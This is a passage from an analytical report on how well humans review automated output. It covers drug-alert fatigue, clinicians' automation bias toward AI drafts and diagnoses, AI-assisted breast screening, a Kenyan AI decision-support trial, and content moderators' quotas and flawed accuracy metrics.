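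Doctors describe both mechanisms. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some said they recognised an alert by its colour or title and cancelled it without reading the rest, and one compared this to "whack-a-mole". Others found it tiring to work out what an alert meant. Some had become more careful after making a mistake, but said the old habit tended to return. Alerts that popped up when a doctor opened a chart for another purpose were especially easy to dismiss.

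### Removing alerts and ranking them

Hospitals have tried switching off the alerts that people ignore most. After a children's hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to a study that Ancker and colleagues cite. Their acceptance rate doubled, from 7% to 14%. But removing half the alerts would have doubled that rate without any change in the pharmacists' behaviour if they had never accepted any of the removed alerts. A better test is whether people respond to the remaining alerts more often than before.

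In *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018) made that test on outpatient prescriptions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital replaced its own record system with a commercial one from Epic in May 2015, and nine months later it hid the mildest interaction alerts.

| | Old system, last 6 months | New system, first 6 months | 6 months before hiding mild alerts | 6 months after |
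|---|---|---|---|---|
| All medication alerts per 100 orders | 9 | 36 | 35 | 28 |
| Most severe interaction alerts accepted | 100% (compulsory) | 8.4% | 9.1% | 12.7% |
| Medium interaction alerts accepted | 29.3% | 7.5% | 6.9% | 9.2% |

The number of interruptive interaction alerts rose about sixfold with the new system, and the acceptance rate fell sharply. Many of the additional alerts were less important, but this can't fully explain the drop, because acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs. For the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole, it fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

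Hiding the mildest alerts halved interaction alerts but recovered only a little of the lost acceptance. Wright and colleagues see this as a sign that alert fatigue is real but that other changes mattered more. Their test was weaker than the halving suggests, because clinicians still received allergy, dose and other warnings. The total number of medication alerts fell by only a fifth and remained three times what it had been under the old system. Clinicians who had already learned to distrust the alerts may also have needed more than six months to change their minds.

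Wright and colleagues think that the main cause was the loss of ranking. The old system blocked the most dangerous combinations outright, required a reason for overriding medium alerts, and showed mild ones as text that did not interrupt. In the new system every interaction alert interrupted, none blocked the order, and only colours, icons and labels marked the severity. When the hospital first introduced ranking in its old system, acceptance of medium alerts rose from 10% to 29%. But the new system also showed alerts when clinicians were about to sign, after most of the work of ordering, and let them override a whole batch with one click, and the study can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of losing the ranking.

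The hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) also ranks its alerts. Its system intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. These gaps partly reflect how serious the problems were, so they don't measure the effect of ranking alone. High acceptance of mandatory alerts is also weak evidence that clinicians paid attention, because the software leaves them little choice. A hospital can use mandatory alerts only where it is confident that the rule is almost always right.

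Machine learning can reduce the number of alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes a commercial product, MedAware, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Compared with the older rule-based system, it generated nearly 100 times fewer alerts and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. That is a large improvement if "eight times" refers to total changes. If it refers to changes per alert, total changes fell by about 92%, and the benefit depends on whether the lost changes mattered.

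Much less is known about how these interventions affected patients. Wright and colleagues did not measure adverse drug events, and the results from Sheba and from the hospital with three alert levels cover prescriptions, not injuries. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined adverse drug events and linked inappropriate overrides to more of them. This is a reason to reduce inappropriate overrides, but it doesn't show that deleting alerts would do so. At the hospital with three levels, deleting every reminder would spare doctors 52,146 messages and lose 517 interceptions. Whether patients would benefit depends on how serious those 517 cases were and how many more of the remaining warnings doctors would heed.

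A decision support system may be worth having even when clinicians override most of its alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites research linking such systems to up to 81% fewer medication errors among hospital patients.

### Total work, interruptions or useless warnings

Uninformative warnings have the strongest evidence against them of the three kinds of workload. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more were repeats, and they almost always accepted the painkiller warning when the patient had no history with the drug. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite is especially useful because it examined mistakes instead of all overrides. Expert reviewers identified inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts, and the only factor associated with them was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time.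 This is a correlation, but clinicians correctly ignoring useless alerts can't explain it.

The evidence against interruptions themselves is weaker. Doctors in Seoul overrode most alerts even though no alerts popped up, and the reduction in Boston brought only a modest improvement. Ancker and colleagues also mention two publications, including the 2006 review, that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share clinicians override. Interruptions probably do the most damage when they come at the wrong moment or bury an important warning among trivial ones.

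Total work has the least evidence against it, mainly because researchers have hardly tested it. A hospital could test it by comparing the same clinician's inappropriate overrides on quiet and busy days. Until someone does, the lack of an effect from annual visits doesn't justify assuming that clinicians can safely handle more patients per hour.

Seniority does little to stop clinicians from dismissing alerts. In Singapore, interns, residents, fellows and attending physicians all dismissed the catheter alert with similar speed. In New York, physicians accepted 0.2% of drug alerts and nurse practitioners accepted 0.9%. Ancker and colleagues think this difference may come from physicians' greater training in pharmacology. That training may help physicians recognise useless warnings, but only if they read the warnings before dismissing them.

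## Doctors checking AI drafts and AI readings

A doctor checking an AI draft has to notice any errors in wording or a diagnosis that the AI produced. When she dismisses a drug alert, by contrast, she is carrying on with a prescription she chose herself, and the alert has already identified the possible problem. A faulty draft looks much like a sound one, and she can send it to the patient with a single click.

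Studying doctors can also help show why reviewers fail. A paid rater who approves a dangerous dose may know no medicine, but a family doctor usually knows the drug well. If she misses the error, the cause is more likely to be too little time, inattention, or the influence of the AI's answer.

### Replies sent with the errors left in

Software can now draft doctors' replies to patients' messages. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply that the doctor could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty replies on average, and only one doctor fixed all four. Nine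 in ten of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Editing a draft was a poor sign of having checked it. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out unedited, which is seven to nine doctors per draft. But 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with the error properly, so between four and eight doctors edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital that logged edits as proof of review would have counted those doctors as careful.

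The study is small and had no group of doctors writing replies from scratch, who would also have made some errors. It didn't vary how much time the doctors had, so any link to hurry is inferred from what we know about real inboxes. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* cites a typical load of about 150 messages a day, handled in an hour and a half, or 36 seconds each. Many of those messages probably need only a glance, but a doctor working at that pace has little time to compare a reply with the patient's record.

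Doctors seem to be warier of drafts at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in pilots with real patients, doctors seldom used the drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they did use. Many felt that the drafts lightened their work, but measurements did not consistently show time savings. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that correcting mistakes can take more time than one might expect with an "assistant".

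A draft saves time only if

checking time + (share of drafts needing repair × repair time) < time to write a reply from scratch.

Suppose a doctor takes 150 seconds to write a reply and 90 seconds to check an AI draft carefully, and 60% of drafts need a repair that takes another 100 seconds. Checking and repairing a draft then takes 150 seconds on average, so the draft saves no time. A doctor who glances at it for ten seconds and repairs nothing saves 140 seconds. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a clinic that adopts drafts to save time may end up rewarding the doctors who check least.

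### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Radiologists, unlike family doctors with an inbox, spend much of their day looking for things that are easy to miss. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had chosen. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

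In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The table compares the two experiments. Its mammography figures come from *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong | Scans with a false AI finding that readers rated normal without AI | With AI |
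|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it fully protected the most experienced readers only in the brain-scan experiment. One reason may be that they could check a mark on an artery by looking at that artery, whereas a rating alone gave them nothing to examine. The brain-scan result is much less certain, though, because each row is based on 30 readings.

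The mammography gap overstates the harm of wrong suggestions because it compares them with right suggestions, which helped the radiologists, rather than with no suggestions. An AI product that gave a wrong rating for 30% of mammograms would also be unusually bad.

Doctors can be misled even with plenty of time and a warning. *Augmentation or erosion* raises the concern that fluent language makes automation bias worse. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases in 75 minutes, or 12.5 minutes per case. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but for half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three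 cases.

Doctors who received only sound advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors who received erroneous advice on three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points. If the errors did no harm on the three cases where both groups received sound advice, the difference on the other three was about 37 points. Doctors could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group did.

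As with the mammograms, the trial compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. Even so, it is hard to blame the doctors' mistakes on hurry or ignorance of the risk. They had about 20 times as long for each case as a primary care doctor has for an average inbox message, and they had recently been taught that the AI could be wrong.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer is not always deference

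In these experiments, a doctor who gave the same wrong answer as the machine might have given it anyway. A trial of AI for lung pathology can separate such errors from ones the AI introduced, because pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without the software. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings with AI, of which the AI got 120 wrong. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error in 93 of those 120 and avoided it in the other 27, just over one in five. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 went from right to wrong.

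So the pathologists and the software tended to fail on the same cases. Based on the trial's totals, pathologists without AI were wrong in about 17% of all their readings, but in at least 68% of their readings of cases that the AI got wrong. This overlap is the covariance from the earlier calculation about two reviewers who both miss an error. It limits what any human check can achieve, since telling a pathologist to be more sceptical won't help with a slide she would have misread alone.

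The pathologists still often deferred to the AI where doing so could cause harm. They had been right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 readings, and in 12 of those they switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one. That is at least three in ten, though chance differences between two readings of the same case may explain some of the switches.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar share with a different design. They had 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. Each doctor first committed to an answer, then saw the AI's answer with links to its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change her own answer. The researchers used an AI model's real answers and did not plant errors in them.

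The effect of such a system on accuracy comes down almost entirely to two groups of cases:

net gain = (cases where only the AI is right × share in which the doctor switches) − (cases where only the doctor is right × share in which she gives way).

In this study the first term was 171 × 64.3%, or 110 answers corrected. The second was 48 × 35.4%, or 17 answers spoiled. Doctors spoiled six more in cases where the AI had agreed with their right answer, and overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Under the formula, an AI system can make doctors better on average even though they resist its errors poorly, but the result could reverse with a weaker system or with doctors who are less often wrong.

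Doctors gave way to the AI more often when they thought its sources supported its answer. In cases where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their answer 23 times out of 25 when they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they judged that at least one did. Trusting a supported answer was sensible in general, because the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question found a supporting source, and 65.8% when they didn't. But the doctors themselves decided what counted as support, and those already inclined to believe the AI may have read its sources more generously, so the study doesn't prove that the citations caused doctors to defer.

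In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. They worked alone or with GPT-4's output in one of three forms, assigned at random: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

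Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, 30.4% of them gave the same wrong answer, about the same share as among those who saw only the diagnosis. Among those who saw a list of possible diagnoses, between 63% and 80% repeated the wrong diagnosis at the top of it. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives ought to encourage doubt.

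However, this may not mean that reasoning makes errors easier to spot. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, but the top diagnosis on its list was right in only 65%. When the researchers kept only cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists who saw the list scored 95.8% and those who saw the reasoning scored 94.0%. More accurate advice probably explains much of the apparent benefit of showing the reasoning.

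Some specialists have done well as reviewers. In the randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses from an AI system called AMIE. The trial found that they usually identified fabrications, and that assessments made with the AI had fewer errors overall. Cardiologists could question AMIE, which corrected itself when asked about a fabrication. They often called the errors mild, for example when AMIE assumed the patient's sex. The 6.5% is their own count, so it excludes any fabrications they missed.

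AI advice was wrong in 22% of the drafts in the message study, 30% of the later mammograms and half the cases in Pakistan, compared with 2.3% in the lung trial. Current models are considerably better than those used in the chatbot trials, so doctors should meet fewer errors. But if the low-prevalence effect carries over from image searches to reading text, doctors will be more likely to miss each remaining error.

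### Screening with fewer readings

Breast screening offers the best evidence that AI can reduce human review without letting more errors through. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned half of its 105,934 women to this standard double reading. For the other half, AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the AI to help detect suspicious areas.

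To find out what screening had missed, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse by the trial's standard. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

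Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading work. If 90% of examinations get one reading and 10% get two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, which is 45% fewer. So the saving came from radiologists doing fewer readings, and doesn't imply that anyone read faster. In a separate laboratory study that *ESR Essentials* cites, readers took 146 seconds per mammogram without AI and 149 seconds with it, while their catch rate rose from 83% to 86%.

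Two large programmes outside Sweden had similar results, though neither was a randomised trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the figures:

- In Germany, radiologists with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share for further tests.
- In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the programme introduced AI, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by a third.

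These results don't contradict the experiments with wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happened when the suggestion was wrong, whereas screening results include every cancer detected, even those a radiologist would have missed alone. The lung trial showed both effects. Most of the AI's errors remained after review, but pathologists changed from wrong to right in 477 readings and lost accuracy in only 32.

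The design of the work probably helped too. In MASAI a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI directed the second reading to the cases where it was most likely to matter. The German system limits the AI's suggestions further. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, it labels examinations as normal or suspicious only when its confidence is high and gives no prediction for the rest. The "suspicious" label is a safety net for radiologists who might otherwise miss a cancer.

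Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's result from radiologists while they read the examinations, so it couldn't sway their first opinion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how examinations above a set risk score then went to a joint discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women.

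Sorting the queue by risk makes cancer more common in the high-risk pile than in an unsorted one, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that this may unconsciously shift the threshold at which a radiologist calls something suspicious. Sorting might therefore counteract the low-prevalence effect in the high-risk pile but worsen it in the low-risk pile, where one radiologist now reads alone. MASAI's overall detection rate is reassuring, but it combines results from both piles.

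These programmes show that radiologists can do fewer readings with good results if software chooses which ones to drop. None of them tested the effect of reading speed or of a longer shift, so the results might not hold if a hospital used the saving to cut staff until the remaining radiologists were as rushed as before.

### The Kenyan clinics where AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a private company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, the AI reviews the clinician's work instead of the reverse. Its tool, AI Consult, comments on what the clinician enters in the patient's record. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an earlier version that worked only if the clinician pressed a button and chose a type of question. The later version runs automatically and shows green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical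 concerns. The clinician has already started to form a plan by then and can ignore the advice.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the decision support tool, which used GPT-4o. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. The officers saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

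Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. The results make an effect that large unlikely, but a modest benefit is still possible. Reviewers found no serious adverse events caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

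Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness of officers' notes higher in the group with AI. Similarly, an earlier study of 40,000 visits to the same clinics linked a nearly identical tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. But officers in the group with AI could copy the software's suggestions into the record, so the better notes may reflect the AI's writing as well as the officers' thinking. That would help explain why patients' outcomes changed less than the notes did.

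An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 91.8% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified. Because so little of the advice was bad, the usual mistake must have been to disregard good advice.

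The opposite happened with the message drafts, where doctors let bad text through. The difference may be partly due to whether the clinician or the AI goes first. An officer who has settled on a diagnosis has to abandon it to follow a red alert, while a doctor with a finished draft has to do extra work to reject it. In both cases it is easiest to leave things as they are. When the clinician goes first, bad AI advice does harm only if the clinician changes a decision because of it, but the clinician can also ignore good advice.

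The median consultation in this trial took 11 minutes in both groups, so officers dealt with the AI's comments without spending noticeably longer on each patient. But the trial did not compare busy and quiet clinics, so it can't show whether officers ignored more of the red alerts when their waiting rooms were full.

### What happens to skill

A doctor can resist a wrong answer only if she can still find the right one. Some evidence from colonoscopy supports Bainbridge's old worry that operators lose skills they stop using. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen.

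Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI, 795 before the centres adopted it and 648 afterwards. In these unassisted colonoscopies, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before adoption and 22.4% after AI had become routine, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, which both strongly affect how many adenomas there are to find.

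All 19 doctors were highly experienced, as The Decoder notes, whereas the programming experiments in the first section involved learners. The detection rate fell at every centre, but The Hospitalist reports that the size of the fall varied greatly. There was no sign that doctors overlooked more of the dangerous growths, though the numbers are too small to be conclusive. Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards, and among patients with any adenoma the average number of advanced ones rose from 0.22 to 0.28.

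The study was observational and covered a single AI system. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes at the centres over the same period, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could have contributed to the drop. The detection rate also can't show whether the doctors had become worse at recognising adenomas or had stopped searching as hard because they were used to the AI's help. If they had only become less watchful, a reminder or a few sessions without AI might restore the old rate fairly quickly. A loss of skill would take longer to repair, and the hospital might not discover it until the software was down.

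## Social media moderators working to a quota

Social media moderators decide whether posts, videos and accounts break a platform's rules. They resemble expert evaluators in that they judge all day, unlike doctors, who check AI drafts between other duties. Most also work to a quota that leaves only seconds for each item, which makes them busy operators. Many work for outsourcing companies, some of which also employ data raters.

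### From a report to an audit

*QUEST* (2021) describes Facebook's system, in which an item enters the queue when a user reports it or software flags it. Facebook also limits the time between an item entering the queue and the final decision. This limit is separate from the quota, which determines how long a moderator can spend looking at the item.

The moderator then works out which rules apply. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 staff in 2020 at an American platform they call FanBase. One team leader began by asking whether a report concerned a user, a message, an image or a whole chat room, because that determined what she looked for. For a spam report, an analyst opened the ticket, confirmed that the message was what the user had reported, and ran its link through a virus checker. If the link was malicious, she deleted it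 and banned the sender. Moderators elsewhere often have to apply the rules from memory, and Blackwell notes in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) that the policies they memorise are complex and change frequently.

Finally, the moderator chooses a label, such as "leave up", "remove" or "de-rank" (show the post to fewer people). The label determines what happens to the post and helps train the software that flags later posts, as *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) explains. An auditor typically rechecks a sample of the moderator's decisions, and the moderator's accuracy score is the share of those decisions the auditor agrees with.

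### Nineteen seconds an item

For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India. These moderators routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That is about 19 seconds per item without a break, or 17 with an hour's break. Their employers also expected at least 95% accuracy.

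*Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025) describes moderators' work, some of which the researchers watched by screen share. On one Indian platform, de-ranking took four steps, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. To keep up her pace, a moderator skipped items that needed de-ranking, so impersonations and similar content often stayed fully visible until a colleague dealt with them. On some other platforms, moderators removed such posts because that was quicker. The same pressure made one moderator too lenient and others too harsh, depending on which action took the fewest clicks.

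Another moderator used software that highlighted suspect words in yellow. The researchers saw her delete these words without considering the context. Her supervisor had told her to make sure that no highlighted words remained, so although her behavior looks like automation bias, teaching her about the bias would have changed little. If the platform then trains its software on her decisions, they will reinforce the software's highlights, including any mistaken ones.

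Moderators also told the researchers that they coped with long guidelines by reducing them to a short list of clear violations. They had reason to put speed first. One freelancer's work group received a message saying that people who couldn't meet the targets could leave.

The researchers' on-screen observations are stronger evidence than the moderators' recollections, but neither shows how often these shortcuts led to wrong decisions. Chatterjee and colleagues didn't count errors or compare the same moderators under a lower quota.

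### Quotas in other countries

Moderators are widely reported to have 7 to 12 seconds for each case and to review 700 to 1,000 cases a shift. These figures come from Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), a labour rights investigation based on interviews with 113 moderators and data labellers in four countries. Altiorem's summary of the report, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, attributes the figures to workers in Colombia and Kenya.

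The daily caseload and the time per case are inconsistent if moderators spend the whole shift reviewing. At 12 seconds each, 1,000 cases take only 3.3 hours of an eight-hour shift, and 700 cases at seven seconds each take less than an hour and a half. The seven to 12 seconds may be the time allowed for viewing a case, with the rest of the shift spent on loading, waiting, breaks and other tasks. The figures may also come from workers in different jobs.

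The first explanation is plausible, because moderators don't review distressing material all day. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), 19 American moderators reported sorting potentially distressing images for an average of 4.7 hours a day, in a working week of about 38 hours. But that figure leaves out time spent on harmless items, so it can't confirm the explanation. It is safer to treat the seconds and the caseload as two separate reports than to calculate one from the other.

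Blackwell says a typical outsourced moderator handles hundreds of items a day but gives no more exact figure. The table spreads each workload evenly over an eight-hour day or a 40-hour week.

| Moderators | Reported workload | Average time for each item |
|---|---|---|
| India (Chatterjee and colleagues) | About 1,500 items a shift | 19 seconds |
| Colombia and Kenya (Equidem) | 700–1,000 cases a shift | 29–41 seconds |
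| United States (FanBase) | 500 tickets a week | 4.8 minutes |

FanBase's moderators were its own employees. They had 60 days of training, could ask colleagues for a second opinion, and had to get one before deleting a very large chat room. They also monitored risky chat rooms, so they had somewhat less than 4.8 minutes for each ticket. A quota therefore doesn't have to leave moderators only seconds for each item, but FanBase was a mid-sized company whose users did much of the moderation in their own chat rooms.

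Other accounts suggest the pressure has increased. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than 40. A moderator in Tunisia said daily video targets had more than doubled in a year, and many moderators reported watching videos at double or triple speed. Some earned up to half their pay from productivity bonuses. A Kenyan moderator quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* described having to process more tasks an hour and meet a higher accuracy threshold.

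Unions and labour organisations collected many of these accounts while campaigning for better conditions, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to take part. Still, researchers and campaigners heard similar accounts in several countries. The accounts are good evidence that moderators are in a hurry, but they include almost no information on catch rates.

### How approving everything can score 98%

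An accuracy target, meant to stop moderators from trading quality for speed, works badly when few posts in the queue break the rules. In a hypothetical queue of 1,500 posts, only 30 (2%) break them.

| Moderator (invented figures) | Violations caught, of 30 | Harmless posts removed, of 1,470 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Catches 40%, with a false alarm rate of 1% | 12 | 15 | 97.8% |
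| Catches 80%, with a false alarm rate of 5% | 24 | 74 | 94.7% |

The moderator who approves everything gets the best score, and the one who catches the most violations misses the 95% target. This third moderator's fault is removing three harmless posts for every violation. But accuracy counts a wrongly removed joke and a missed death threat as one error each, so it can't show whether the extra removals were justified.

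Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, found the same problem with real comments. They built a simple keyword filter and tested it on 1.7 million news-site comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, compared with 94.1% for leaving up every comment, but it found only 33% of the toxic ones.

A moderator who approves everything can meet a 95% target only if less than 5% of the queue breaks the rules. The share is often higher, because software and users have already selected what moderators see. If 30% of the queue broke the rules, approving everything would score 70%, and an audit would quickly expose it. But some queues consist mostly of harmless posts. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), which describes work at Google, gives unreliable user reports and rare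 incidents as examples.

A moderator who looks properly only at posts with an obvious warning sign can keep a high score because most of the others are harmless. This is a more realistic danger than a moderator who approves everything, which none of the accounts from India or elsewhere describes.

### What an audit has to sample

A small random audit won't reveal the problem. A sample of 100 decisions from the hypothetical queue would include two violations on average, so a moderator who approved everything would score 95% or better in about 98 of 100 such audits.

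To find out what gets through, a platform has to sample separately from:

- removed posts, to see how many were harmless
- approved posts, to see how many broke the rules
- skipped posts, since a moderator who avoids slow items makes no decision that an auditor could mark as wrong
- posts that never reached a moderator, to see what the software failed to escalate.

Approved posts need a large sample because violations among them are rare. Suppose that a share *p* of them break the rules, and the platform wants an estimate within a fifth of the true value with 95% confidence. A random sample must then contain about

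(1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − *p*) / *p* posts.

This is about 4,700 posts when *p* is 2%, or more than three days of one Indian moderator's decisions, and about 96,000 posts when *p* is one in 1,000. Auditing every moderator this thoroughly would cost too much, but a platform could do it for a whole team or policy.

Wei and colleagues had software sort comments by how likely they were to be toxic, then sampled from every group, which saved up to half the labelling in their simulations. Sorting errors make the method less efficient but don't bias the result, because people still label the sample and every group counts in proportion to its size. Manickavasagam (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describes a system that also replaces most of the human labelling with a language model's. It samples what users saw each day, favouring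 popular and risky posts, and corrects the estimate for this. People check the model only on a reference set. This makes daily estimates affordable, but if a similar model also moderates the platform, the audit may miss the same violations.

The auditors' standards affect the result too. On Instagram, the measured share of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples. If that is right, about a third of what reviewers now count as violations would have passed the previous audit.

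### What researchers have measured

The most useful experiment would give professional moderators different quotas and count their errors, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest studies each vary something other than the quota or measure something other than errors.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them, and they missed a smaller proportion when cancerous images were more common. This low-prevalence effect occurred even though the researchers had told the students in advance what share would be cancerous.

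Majority votes among seven students missed even more of the rare cancerous cells. Voting helps only when each person is more likely than not to be right about an item. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) recommends several independent reviews of each post to reduce moderators' errors. That is good advice for violations most moderators recognise, but when most of them miss a rare violation, extra votes could confirm the mistake. It is unknown how far the result from cell images applies to hateful posts.

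Some posts also take longer to judge than others. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025), 1,854 American adults each saw 15 pairs of invented posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to violate a policy. The median decision took 11.2 seconds. When both posts used the same slur, or neither used one, people took 4.5 seconds longer on average. They decided fastest when a homophobic or racist post appeared beside an innocuous one. Without such a difference, they had to weigh the topic, the author's identity and other details.

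A flat quota doesn't account for this variation. A moderator who spends 40 seconds on an ambiguous post has to make up the time on others. This gives moderators a reason to pick quick items first, and the University of Queensland reports that moderators in India did so. But Davidson measured time but not errors, and choosing between two posts is a different task from checking one post against a long list of rules. The participants also had no quota, so the 11.2 seconds doesn't show that 19 seconds is enough.

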